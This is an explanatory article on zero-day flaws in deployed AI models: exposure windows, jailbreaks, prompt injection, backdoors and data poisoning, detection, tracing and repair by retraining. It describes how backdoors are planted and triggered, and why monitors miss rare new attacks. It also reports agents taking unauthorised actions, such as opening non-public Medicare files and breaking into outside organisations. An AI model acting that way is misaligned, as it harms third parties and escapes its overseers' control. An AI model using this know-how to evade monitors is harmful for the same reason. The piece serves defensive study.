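# Zero-day vulnerabilities in deployed AI models: the window between discovering a flaw and shipping a fixed model

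## What a zero-day flaw in a model is and how the window is measured

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that the people responsible for it do not yet know about. The name refers to the zero days they have had to prepare a fix when an attacker first uses the flaw. The term comes from ordinary software, where developers usually fix a flaw by correcting the code and publishing a patch for users to install.

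Machine-learning models have zero-day flaws too. A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training adjusts until the function gives good answers on example data. A model flaw is a property of the trained model, whether accidental or planted, that lets some inputs produce harmful or wrong behaviour. For example, a language model may give dangerous instructions when a user words the request in an odd way, or a vision model in a car may misread a road sign that has a few stickers on it. Developers can rarely remove such a flaw by editing code. They usually have to change the weights, check that the model still does everything else properly, and deliver it to every user. Attackers can keep using the old model in the meantime.

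### The dates that bound the window

Security researchers describe the life of a software flaw as a series of dates. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, list seven, and each has a counterpart for a deployed model:

| Date | Ordinary software | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw introduced | A version with the bug reaches users | Weights with the flaw reach users |
| Flaw first exploited | An attacker uses a working exploit | An attacker uses inputs that trigger the flaw |
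| Developer learns of it | Testing or an outside report reveals the bug | Testing, monitoring or an outside report reveals the behaviour |
| Public disclosure | An advisory describes the bug | An advisory, paper or post describes the attack |
| Stopgap available | Antivirus signatures detect the exploit | A filter blocks the triggering inputs |
| Fix published | The developer releases a patch | The developer releases a corrected model |
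| Fix installed | Vulnerable machines everywhere have the patch | Nearly every copy runs the corrected model |

An attacker may find the flaw before or after the developer does, and Bilge and Dumitras note that it is generally impossible to establish which. *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000) similarly notes that discovery often leaves no trace, because the discoverer may never tell anyone. The paper also measures the window from deployment, since a bug that exists only in an internal test version endangers nobody.

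These uncertainties affect the definition of a zero-day. Bilge and Dumitras treat the day of public disclosure as day zero because they cannot tell when a developer learned of a flaw. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, ask for evidence that someone found and exploited the flaw before the developer or the public knew of it. That test would exclude most known model flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the summary of a 2022 expert workshop, reports that most information about such flaws has come from academic work, security companies and developers' own testers, with few confirmed attacks. For models, it is therefore more useful to define a zero-day more broadly, as a flaw for which those responsible have had no time to prepare a fix because they did not know of it.

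In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2000), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the whole span the "window of exposure" and counted it as over only when users had installed the patch. For a model, this window runs from when an attacker could first exploit the flaw until nearly every deployed copy has a fix or some other protection.

### Measured windows in software

The best-known measurement comes from Bilge and Dumitras at the antivirus company Symantec, who had records of the program files downloaded on 11 million users' computers. They started with publicly known flaws, identified the malicious files that exploited each one, and searched the records for the first appearance of those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using a zero-day.

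They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The time from first sighting to public disclosure ranged from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. (The dates the paper lists for the 18 flaws average closer to 360 days, so the 312-day average is approximate.) Dumitraș, in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, calls the durations lower bounds because an attack may have begun before the first file in the records.

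Jibunoh and colleagues report much shorter times, with a mean of 34.2 days, a median of 9 and a range from 1 day to 834. The mean is almost four times the median, so a few very slow cases must account for much of the average. The figures appear to come from a catalogue of 380 exploited flaws kept by Project Zero, a security research team at Google. The catalogue records each flaw's discovery and patch dates.

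The two studies start the clock at different points. Bilge and Dumitras start it at the attackers' first visible use, so their figure includes all the months in which no defender knew about the flaw. A clock that starts at a recorded discovery leaves those months out and measures little more than the developer's repair time. The rules for Project Zero's catalogue, *0day "In the Wild"*, also narrow what gets counted. The team enters a discovery date only when the person reporting the flaw supplies an exact one, and it lists only attacks that somebody detected or could confidently infer from leaked tools. In its introduction to the data, Project Zero gives an early average of 15 days to patch a flaw under active attack and warns that nobody knows how many zero-day attacks go undetected.

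Jibunoh and colleagues also analyse a larger catalogue, in which developers patched 71.3% of the flaws on the day of discovery and only 1.9% after more than 90 days. Few developers can write and test a patch within hours, so many of the "discovery" dates are probably announcement dates. From the gap between their average and that of Bilge and Dumitras, they infer that many claimed detections of zero-day attacks really happened after disclosure. That may be true, but the gap is poor evidence for it because the two studies measure from different events.

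For comparison with models, the 34-day mean is closer to the time a developer needs to fix a flaw after learning of it, and the 312-day average is closer to the time an attacker has before anyone else finds out. Neither figure includes the time users take to install the patch.

### A model has no faulty line

A software patch can be small because a program's behaviour can be traced to specific lines of code. If a program accepts a password that is too long, the length check is wrong or missing, and a programmer can correct or add it and leave the rest of the code alone. The program handles inputs that never reach the changed code as it did before.

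A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current systems, passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers using the model's weights. Behaviour such as refusing a request or recognising a stop sign depends on many weights acting together, and the same weights also affect answers unrelated to the flaw. Changing them to correct one answer can therefore alter others.

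Researchers have tried to repair models by searching for the weights most responsible for an error. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on repairing neural networks, reviews several such attempts and notes that one of them, NNrepair, can work on only one layer at a time, though a fault may span several. *AtPatch* (2026) borrows from hot patching, a technique that replaces faulty segments of a program while it runs. A model has no such segments, so AtPatch leaves the weights unchanged. When it detects a suspicious pattern, it adjusts the model's attention, the calculation of how much each part of an input should count.

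### Three kinds of flaw

Whether a fix requires new weights depends on where the fault lies.

An attacker can find inputs that a model handles wrongly even though it works well on ordinary material and nobody tampered with its training. Musser and colleagues mention image and voice recognition systems that researchers fooled with changes no human could perceive. The common forms for language models are jailbreaks, which get the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and prompt injections, which hide text in material the model reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. Removing such a weakness from the model itself takes new weights, though a filter in front of the model may block many attacks much sooner.

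Even new weights may not be enough to fix prompt injection. In SQL injection, an older and similar attack, the attacker enters database commands in a form field. Programmers can prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database cannot treat the text as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that prompt injection may therefore never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises system owners to manage it as a residual risk through design and operation, because no product will remove it.

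Other flaws are deliberate. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a phrase or a mark in the corner of an image. One way to plant it is data poisoning, or corrupting the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Here too, a lasting repair usually requires new weights. If the training data was poisoned, the developer also has to remove the corrupted data before retraining, because it could restore the backdoor.

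The remaining flaws lie in the software around the model, which collects its inputs, gives it access to tools and acts on its outputs. An ordinary patch can fix these flaws without changing the weights. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that the correct patch changed a median of 43 lines in a single file in the cases examined, compared with 14 lines for other flaws in the wider body of software for language models. These flaws are not trivial to fix, as the existing repair methods tested in the study fixed only about a quarter of the cases.

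One attack can involve more than one kind of fault. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes an assistant to forward private files. The attack works because the model, as trained, fails to tell instructions from data, and because ordinary code allows the assistant to send files without asking. A programmer could withdraw that permission in an afternoon and prevent the theft, but the model would remain just as easy to mislead. Musser and colleagues draw a similar line, using "AI model" for the trained parameters and "AI system" for the model together with the software, sensors and hardware around it.

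### What counts as a patch

The word "patch" is fairly clear in software, where the faulty code is either still there or gone, and users can tell which from the version number. Musser and colleagues give four reasons why the word fits models badly.

- A model flaw grows out of the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers find it hard to predict before they have trained the model, and hard to rule out afterwards, because nobody can test every possible input.
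- Removing the flaw may require retraining, which can be expensive, and may not be feasible at all. The retrained model may also do worse on harmless inputs.
- Models multiply and change. Some organisations retrain continuously on new data, and others adapt a central model separately on many devices. An attack on one version may fail on the next, and so may the defence against it.
- People often disagree about whether a behaviour is a vulnerability at all. Someone who wears sunglasses makes a face recognition system less accurate, and it is hard to say whether that is an attack or a normal part of life that the system ought to handle.

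They therefore expected developers to rely more on mitigation, which lowers the risk, than on remediation, which removes the flaw, and to leave some systems online with known flaws. Most participants in their workshop thought the existing procedures for tracking and disclosing software flaws were broad enough to cover many model flaws if people who understand machine learning help apply the procedures, and they did not conclude that models need separate institutions.

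*PatchBench* (2026), a test set for methods that repair language models, defines a patchable failure narrowly, as a clearly harmful request paired with an answer in which a particular model gave usable help. It excludes vague or borderline answers because nobody could be sure whether a repair had worked on them. This definition gives a repair method a definite target and gives researchers a place to look for regressions, which are cases that the old model handled correctly and the updated one gets wrong. But success on one pair proves little about how the updated model handles the same request in other words, and an attacker is free to rephrase it.

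A more practical standard for fixing a deployed model has to be a matter of degree. Developers can measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, on many variants of an attack, including variants they did not use in the repair. They can then report, for example, that a new model lowers the rate from 50% to 1%, with a stated number of regressions. Whether that counts as a patch depends on how much harm the remaining 1% can do, which may differ between a chatbot and an insulin pump.

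### Counting successful attacks

If fixes are partial, the length of the window alone says too little about the danger. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, suggested drawing danger as a curve over time and treating the window of exposure as the area beneath it. In his account the danger grows as more people learn of a flaw, jumps when someone publishes an automatic tool for exploiting it, and falls after the patch without ever reaching zero. A simple formula puts numbers on that area. Divide the window into stages within which conditions stay roughly constant, and add up the stages:

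**Expected successful attacks = the sum, over all stages, of (attempts per day × attack success rate × share of copies unprotected × days)**

The share of unprotected copies measures delivery of the fix, so it falls as users receive it. A filter on every copy should be counted in the attack success rate instead, and counting it in both places would exaggerate its effect.

Take an invented example. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a day against a model, half of the attempts succeed, every copy is exposed, and the developer needs 40 days to deliver a fixed model to everyone at once. Then 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 × 40 = 20,000 attacks succeed. Now suppose that at the end of day 2 the developer switches on a filter that stops 99% of the attacks that would have succeeded:

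| Stage | Attempts per day | Success rate | Share unprotected | Days | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 2 | 1,000 |
| With the filter | 1,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 38 | 190 |
| Total | | | | 40 | 1,190 |

The filter prevents about 94% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, although the flawed weights stay in use for just as long. Most of the remaining successful attacks happen in the first two days. Switching the filter on one day earlier would cut the total to 695, while shipping the fixed model in 20 days instead of 40 would cut it only to 1,090.

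These results depend heavily on the filter. If attackers learn to get around it and it stops only 80% of the attacks, 4,800 succeed, and the release date of the fixed model matters much more. Slow delivery also adds to the count. Without a filter, if half the copies kept the old weights for 20 days after the release, 5,000 more attacks would succeed.

The number of attempts is the least certain input because it can change so much within a single window. Bilge and Dumitras recorded between 2 and 100,000 times as many attacks on the flaws they studied after public disclosure as before it. But even ten attempts a day can matter if they go unnoticed for long enough. If attackers in the invented example had secretly exploited the flaw at that rate for 312 days, 1,560 attacks would have succeeded before the developer's clock started, more than in the 40 days with the filter.

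## Detecting a flaw and tracing its cause

Ordinary software often crashes or logs an error when it fails. But a model that misreads a road sign or follows a hidden instruction returns its answer in the usual format, and the program around it keeps running. Someone has to compare the answer with the correct one to discover the mistake.

Developers often get the correct answers, called labels, late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower its model approved will repay the loan, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. A biopsy may reveal a tumour that a model missed, but doctors do not biopsy most patients whose scans the model marks as clear. Until labels arrive, developers can watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the mix of inputs or a jump in one kind of output, though a few attacks a day among a million requests barely change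 either.

### How developers find out

Developers have more control over monitoring than over any other way of detecting a flaw. Monitoring depends on records of the model's inputs and outputs, but privacy rules and storage costs limit those records, and a model inside a car or a medical device may never send them back. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and concluded that machine-learning systems gave security analysts almost no usable information about how they were operating. They recommended that developers log the most consequential events and send the records to the tools analysts already use to look for intrusions.

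Users complain only if they notice a failure and have a reason to report it. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has no such reason, and the victim of a prompt injection may never see the hidden text. The complaints that do arrive often describe what look like ordinary mistakes. They may also reach the wrong company. Ten of the 28 organisations used machine learning as a cloud service, so they would have to pass a customer's complaint on to the provider that trained the model.

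Outside researchers usually bring better evidence, with worked examples and measured success rates, but they may spend months testing an attack and writing it up before they contact anyone. An accident gets attention at once, but investigators have to rule out a broken sensor, a software bug and human error. If the device kept no copy of the model's input, they may never find out whether the model failed.

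Two cases from 2026 give an idea of the delays at leading AI companies. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, opened non-public Medicare files. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 44 and 74 days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents dating back to April, in which its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic may have noticed the incidents well before then and spent part of the interval investigating. Both cases involved unauthorised actions by models rather than attacks on them, so the delays do not measure how long a zero-day stays hidden. They are still relevant to monitoring, because a developer looking for either kind of event has to find a few harmful actions among a great many normal ones.

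### Rare attacks and false alarms

The attackers in the invented example at the end of the last section made ten attempts a day and stayed hidden for 312 days. Suppose their attempts arrive among a million harmless requests a day, and the developer runs a detector that flags 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests. The detector then raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9 real ones. In general:

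**Share of alarms that are real = (attacks × detection rate) ÷ (attacks × detection rate + harmless requests × false-alarm rate)**

Here the share is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%. At three minutes per alarm, staff would need about 50 hours to check one day's alarms, so most developers would check a sample instead. One recognised attack is enough to reveal the flaw, so a sample of 100 alarms a day is adequate if the detection rate is 90%. But developers measure detection rates on attacks they already know, and a detector may flag far fewer attempts to exploit a new flaw. The table compares detection rates of 90% and 5%.

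| | Detector flags 90% of attacks | Detector flags 5% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms per day | 9 | 0.5 |
| False alarms per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Real alarms in a daily sample of 100 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Average wait before staff see a real one | About 1 day | About 20 days |

In the second case, the attackers make about 200 attempts before a staff member looks at one, and that person may still dismiss it after seeing about 2,000 false alarms.

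Developers can pass every alarm to a second detector. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain each day, few enough for a small team to check. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Detectors trained on the same known attacks will tend to flag the same odd but harmless requests and miss the same new attack, so the real gain is probably smaller.

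### Reproducing the failure

Once a report looks credible, staff try to reproduce the failure. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt may produce a refusal once and dangerous instructions the next time. To recreate the conditions, staff need the exact model version, the sampling settings, the operator's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the model read. A user's screenshot contains little of this. Even when staff have all of it, small numerical differences between runs on shared hardware can change the output.

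A few clean runs are weak evidence that a flaw is absent. If a prompt causes the failure 2% of the time, 50 runs have a 36% chance of showing no failure, and staff need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five failed attempts to reproduce a flaw are therefore a poor reason to close a case. An attacker who tries the same prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A triage report should state the failure rate and the number of runs behind it.

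Staff also have to decide whether they have found a single failure or a class of failures. They can reword the prompt, translate it, or photograph a misread sign from other angles, and measure the failure rate each time. If only the original input fails, it may be an ordinary error. If many variants fail, the developer needs to know roughly which inputs are affected, because any filter or new training data has to cover them.

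A backdoor may respond to more than the exact trigger its author chose. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a study behind a Microsoft scanning tool, tested partial triggers on three groups of backdoored language models. In the smallest models, which have 270 million weights, a single token (a word or word fragment) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were less susceptible, but the study found no clear pattern by model size. An investigator who finds one triggering phrase can therefore expect others to work, though how many depends on the model.

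After confirming an attack, responders have to work out which other systems it affects and contain the damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe both steps as difficult because other systems often depend on the model's output. They also list basic unsettled questions, such as whether investigators should collect the model file, the queries, the training data or the hardware. They asked 28 organisations about their readiness, and of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, apparently because it adds three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily.) Only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

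Of the 28 organisations in the sample, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and should have been better prepared than most. The sample left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. The interviews also predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they are weak evidence about how responders would cope in 2026.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

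If an attacker planted the flaw, the developer needs to find the poisoned training examples. Every example may have influenced the final weights a little, and poisoned examples usually work only as a group, so removing examples one at a time reveals almost nothing. Testing every possible group would take far too long.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, proposed a method that works by elimination. The investigator starts with the model, all of its training data, and one input that triggered the attack together with the wrong answer it produced. The method then has five steps:

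1. For each training example, calculate which way the weights would move if the model had to give every possible answer equal probability on that example. This estimates the effect of forgetting it.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Make a copy of the model "unlearn" one cluster, by training it to give equal probabilities on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
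4. Run the attack input through the altered copy. If the copy gives the wrong answer with at least as much confidence as before, the cluster did not cause the attack, and the investigator sets it aside.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining examples, and stop when no further cluster can be set aside.

In one test on an image classifier, the original model gave the attacker's chosen answer a probability of about 91%. That probability rose to about 98% after the model unlearned an innocent cluster, but fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned the poisoned cluster. A gap this wide makes the decision in step 4 easy. (The paper reports these results as losses of 0.09, 0.02 and 6.91, where a loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.)

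Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 attack inputs for each. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples (recall). Each trace took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one machine. An older technique, which estimates the influence of each example separately, scored below 69% on both measures on a small dataset and had not finished after 15 days on a large one.

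The method can also help with triage. When a wrong answer comes from an input that an attacker has subtly altered, or from an ordinary error, the first round finds no cluster that it can set aside, so the investigator can rule out poisoning. In tests with four ways of altering inputs and with ordinary errors, the method never wrongly identified poisoning as the cause.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones. In the tests, this weakened the attack much faster than it weakened the tracing. The paper's overview gives the largest loss of precision or recall as less than 4%, although one of its tables shows precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1% when the attacker added 10,000 decoy examples. With that many decoys, the attack worked only 21% of the time. A greater worry is a "false flag", an input designed to make the method identify an innocent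 data supplier as the source. Shan and colleagues advise having a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The developer also needs trustworthy records of where each example came from, since a list of poisoned files does not identify who supplied them.

Sometimes the developer does not hold the training data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only weight updates to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to this setting to identify the malicious participants.

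### 250 documents

Shan and colleagues worked with image and malware classifiers, and their largest dataset had 2.6 million images. They poisoned 10% of the training data in their standard backdoor tests. Large language models train on far more data, and an attacker can succeed by poisoning a far smaller share of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times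 as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the average training document were about 1,000 tokens long, the model would have trained on roughly 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250.

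Shan and colleagues' tracing method would also be harder to use at this scale. It needs access to all the training data, and each unlearning step involves training on both the suspect cluster and the rest. It is also designed for a single wrong label, whereas a language model's failure may be a paragraph that is harmful in some wordings and harmless in others. Nothing in the paper rules out an adapted version, but its accuracy figures can't be assumed to hold for language models.

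The 250-document result has limits too. Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues trained no model from scratch with more than 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, but the rate varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

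Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model, without the training data. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. A developer who finds the part of a model that reacts to a trigger may therefore still need to find the part to change.

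### Scanning models for backdoors

Developers can also search for a backdoor before anyone uses it. This matters most to companies that download a model someone else trained, because they have no training data to inspect. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on this. The researchers prompt the model with the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and collect 510 outputs, some of which may contain the trigger. They extract fragments that keep recurring and place each one in front of ordinary prompts. A fragment is a likely trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if it changes the output a great deal and makes it unusually predictable. Finally, the researchers test whether the ten best candidates actually change the model's behaviour.

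Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that make a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The study also tested two rival scanners, which found fewer backdoors than they had in the papers that introduced them. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from the company's own tests and may fall in the same way when other groups try it on other models.

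Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can reach a model only through an online service cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The final test shows another limit: the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but to find the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers measured security faults in the code the model wrote, so they had to know which kind of harm to look for.

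A backdoor can be triggered by meaning as well as by a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to a user who seems obsessed with a fictional series, regardless of wording. The researchers let the model generate 512 texts freely to check whether the backdoor would leak, which Microsoft's scanner relies on. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's basic premise, not the complete tool, but it suggests that backdoors triggered by meaning are much harder to find this way.

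Another approach examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found that a published detection score gave false alarms on two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The published false-alarm rate was based only on models trained in one way. After the researchers rescaled the score, it flagged none of the six clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The margin between backdoored models and the alarm threshold was narrower on other model families, and for one family the threshold was based on a single clean model.

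The base-rate problem also arises when someone scans a whole library of models. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-on files that adapt image generators. It detects 96.55% of files with backdoors and falsely flags 10.95% of clean ones. If 10 files in a library of 1,000 had backdoors, the scanner would flag nearly all 10, along with about 108 clean files. Reviewing about 118 files instead of 1,000 could still save a lot of work, but the flagged files shouldn't be deleted automatically because most of them would be clean.

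People who lack the weights can only study a model's outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next input and checked whether a backdoor's trigger appeared. Across six backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 23 of 1,067 rounds (2.16%), while the clean versions produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds (0.17%). Running more rounds raises the chance of both detection and false alarms. If those rates held for every model and round, 100 rounds would find a backdoor about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time. However, the rates varied by model. Qwen-3 accounted for 10 of the 23 detections, and both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

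## Why retraining with counter-data is slow

Once developers know which inputs trigger a flaw, they usually repair it by training the model on counter-data, examples that pair those inputs with the correct behaviour. For a misread stop sign, an example could be a photograph of a sign with stickers on it, labelled "stop". For a prompt injection, it could be an email containing a hidden instruction, paired with a response that ignores the instruction and does what the user asked. The training run may take only hours, but preparing the examples and checking the result usually take longer, and developers often have to do both several times.

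### The work in order

A typical repair has seven steps:

1. Collect inputs that fail, from reports, logs and the developer's own tests. This takes longest when the failure is rare or the logs did not keep the inputs.
2. Generate variants of them. Software can reword a prompt thousands of times in an hour, but a crew photographing real signs in the rain has to wait for rain.
3. Label each variant with the correct behaviour. The time depends on who is able to judge it.
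4. Mix the new examples with ordinary training data, so that the model keeps its other abilities. Staff often find the right proportion by trial and error.
5. Train the model. The time depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips available.
6. Measure the attack success rate on variants kept out of the training data, and measure performance on ordinary tasks.
7. Repeat with the inputs that still fail.

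Labelling is often the slowest step. If two people each spend a minute on every one of 10,000 variants, the labelling takes 333 hours of work, which is most of a working week for a team of ten. If the variants are medical scans and two radiologists each need ten minutes per scan, the total is 3,333 hours.

The rounds cannot overlap much, because each one starts from the failures of the model from the previous round. Suppose a round takes 1 day to generate variants, 5 to label them, 1 to train and 2 to measure. Four rounds then take 36 days. Training ten times faster would save only 3.6 days, while cutting labelling to half a day per round would save 18. Buying more chips therefore helps little unless training takes up most of each round.

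Data for this work has long been scarce. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users for *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They compared two public collections of speech recordings. The one for training models to detect faked voices had 18,000 recordings, while the one for recognising spoken commands had more than 65,000. The researchers warned that collections of hostile inputs may be too small for any model to learn the task well, because attackers can use a much wider range of inputs than anyone has recorded.

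### Full retraining and fine-tuning

Full retraining starts from random weights and repeats all of the original training with the counter-data included. Fine-tuning continues from the existing weights with far fewer examples and costs much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually complete cost figures. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training a large language model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in a *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, give the cost of turning that model into one that reasons at length. They mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

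| Training | Chip-hours | Time if spread over 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, all training | 2,788,000 | 57 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, further training for reasoning | 147,000 | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, its own final fine-tuning stage | 5,000 | 2.4 hours |

The last column is calculated by division, although the DeepSeek-R1 runs actually used 512 chips. The V3 figures leave out earlier experiments. None of these runs was a repair, and a repair might need far less fine-tuning than the runs in the two lower rows did. But the table shows why developers fine-tune whenever they can, because a failed attempt wastes hours or days rather than the two months lost when a full retraining fails.

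Deleting 250 poisoned documents from the training data does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. To get a model that never saw those documents, the developer has to train it again, or at least restart from a copy of the weights saved before training reached them. Fine-tuning the existing model is quicker but not always enough, and the developer still has to prove that the backdoor is gone.

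New weights may also disrupt the software that depends on the model. Evtimov and colleagues saw this in systems where later code expected the model's outputs to follow a particular statistical pattern. Systems that used stored outputs had to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one had produced enough data for engineers to adapt the code. As a result, flaws often remained exploitable for long periods. The researchers found it faster to leave the model unchanged and protect it with separate defences, which developers can also train on generated variants.

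### Training against the worst permitted input

Developers could wait for attackers to supply failing inputs, or they can search for them during training. The second approach is called adversarial training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single expression:

**min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

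- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- δ (delta) is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S often allows every pixel to change by a small amount.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y.
- E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data.

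The inner part, "max over δ", searches for the permitted change that produces the highest loss. The outer part, "min over θ", adjusts the weights to minimize that loss on average. If a photograph has a loss of 0.1 unchanged and 2.0 after the worst permitted change, adversarial training tries to reduce the 2.0 instead of the 0.1 that ordinary training would target.

The training program searches for the worst change to an image in small steps, because no formula gives it directly. At each step, it runs the model forwards to get the loss, then backwards to calculate how each pixel affects the loss, and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it. After k steps, it runs the model forwards and backwards once more to update the weights. Ordinary training needs only that last pair of passes, so each update takes about k + 1 times as much computation. Madry and colleagues used seven steps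 on a standard set of small photographs, which makes each update take about eight times as long and would extend a three-day run to 24 days.

Researchers soon found faster methods. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used each backward pass to change both the image and the weights. They reported training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods, with similar robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, took a single inner step from a random starting point. Their model reached 45% accuracy under attack on the same small photographs after six minutes of training. Single-step training can suddenly produce a model that resists the single-step attack but has almost no resistance to a stronger one, so developers who use it have to keep testing against the stronger, slower attack during training.

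Cheaper updates do not reduce the amount of data needed. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simplified problem in which a model sorts points, each made up of d numbers, into two overlapping clouds. One labelled example can be enough for the model to sort ordinary points accurately. If an attacker shifts every number slightly, the examples needed for accurate sorting grow roughly with the square root of d. A 32 by 32 pixel photograph has 3,072 numbers, and a 224 by 224 one has 150,528. If real images followed the same rule, the larger size would need about seven times as many examples.

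The result from the first simplified problem may not hold for real images. In a second simplified problem, with binary inputs, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple extra processing step removed most of the need for more data. In their experiments on real photographs, however, models learned to resist attacks on nearly all their training images but on only about half of new ones. A developer whose repaired model resists every attack in its training set should therefore expect much worse results on attacks it has not seen.

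Language models make the inner search harder. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel, so the search has to try whole texts, and each trial may require the model to carry out a long task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a second language model to do this search by writing prompt injections, trying them on a target model and revising them. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. That is a lot of computing power for a tool whose only purpose is to find failures, though the paper gives no figure in chip-hours or days.

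### Fixing the examples but not the class

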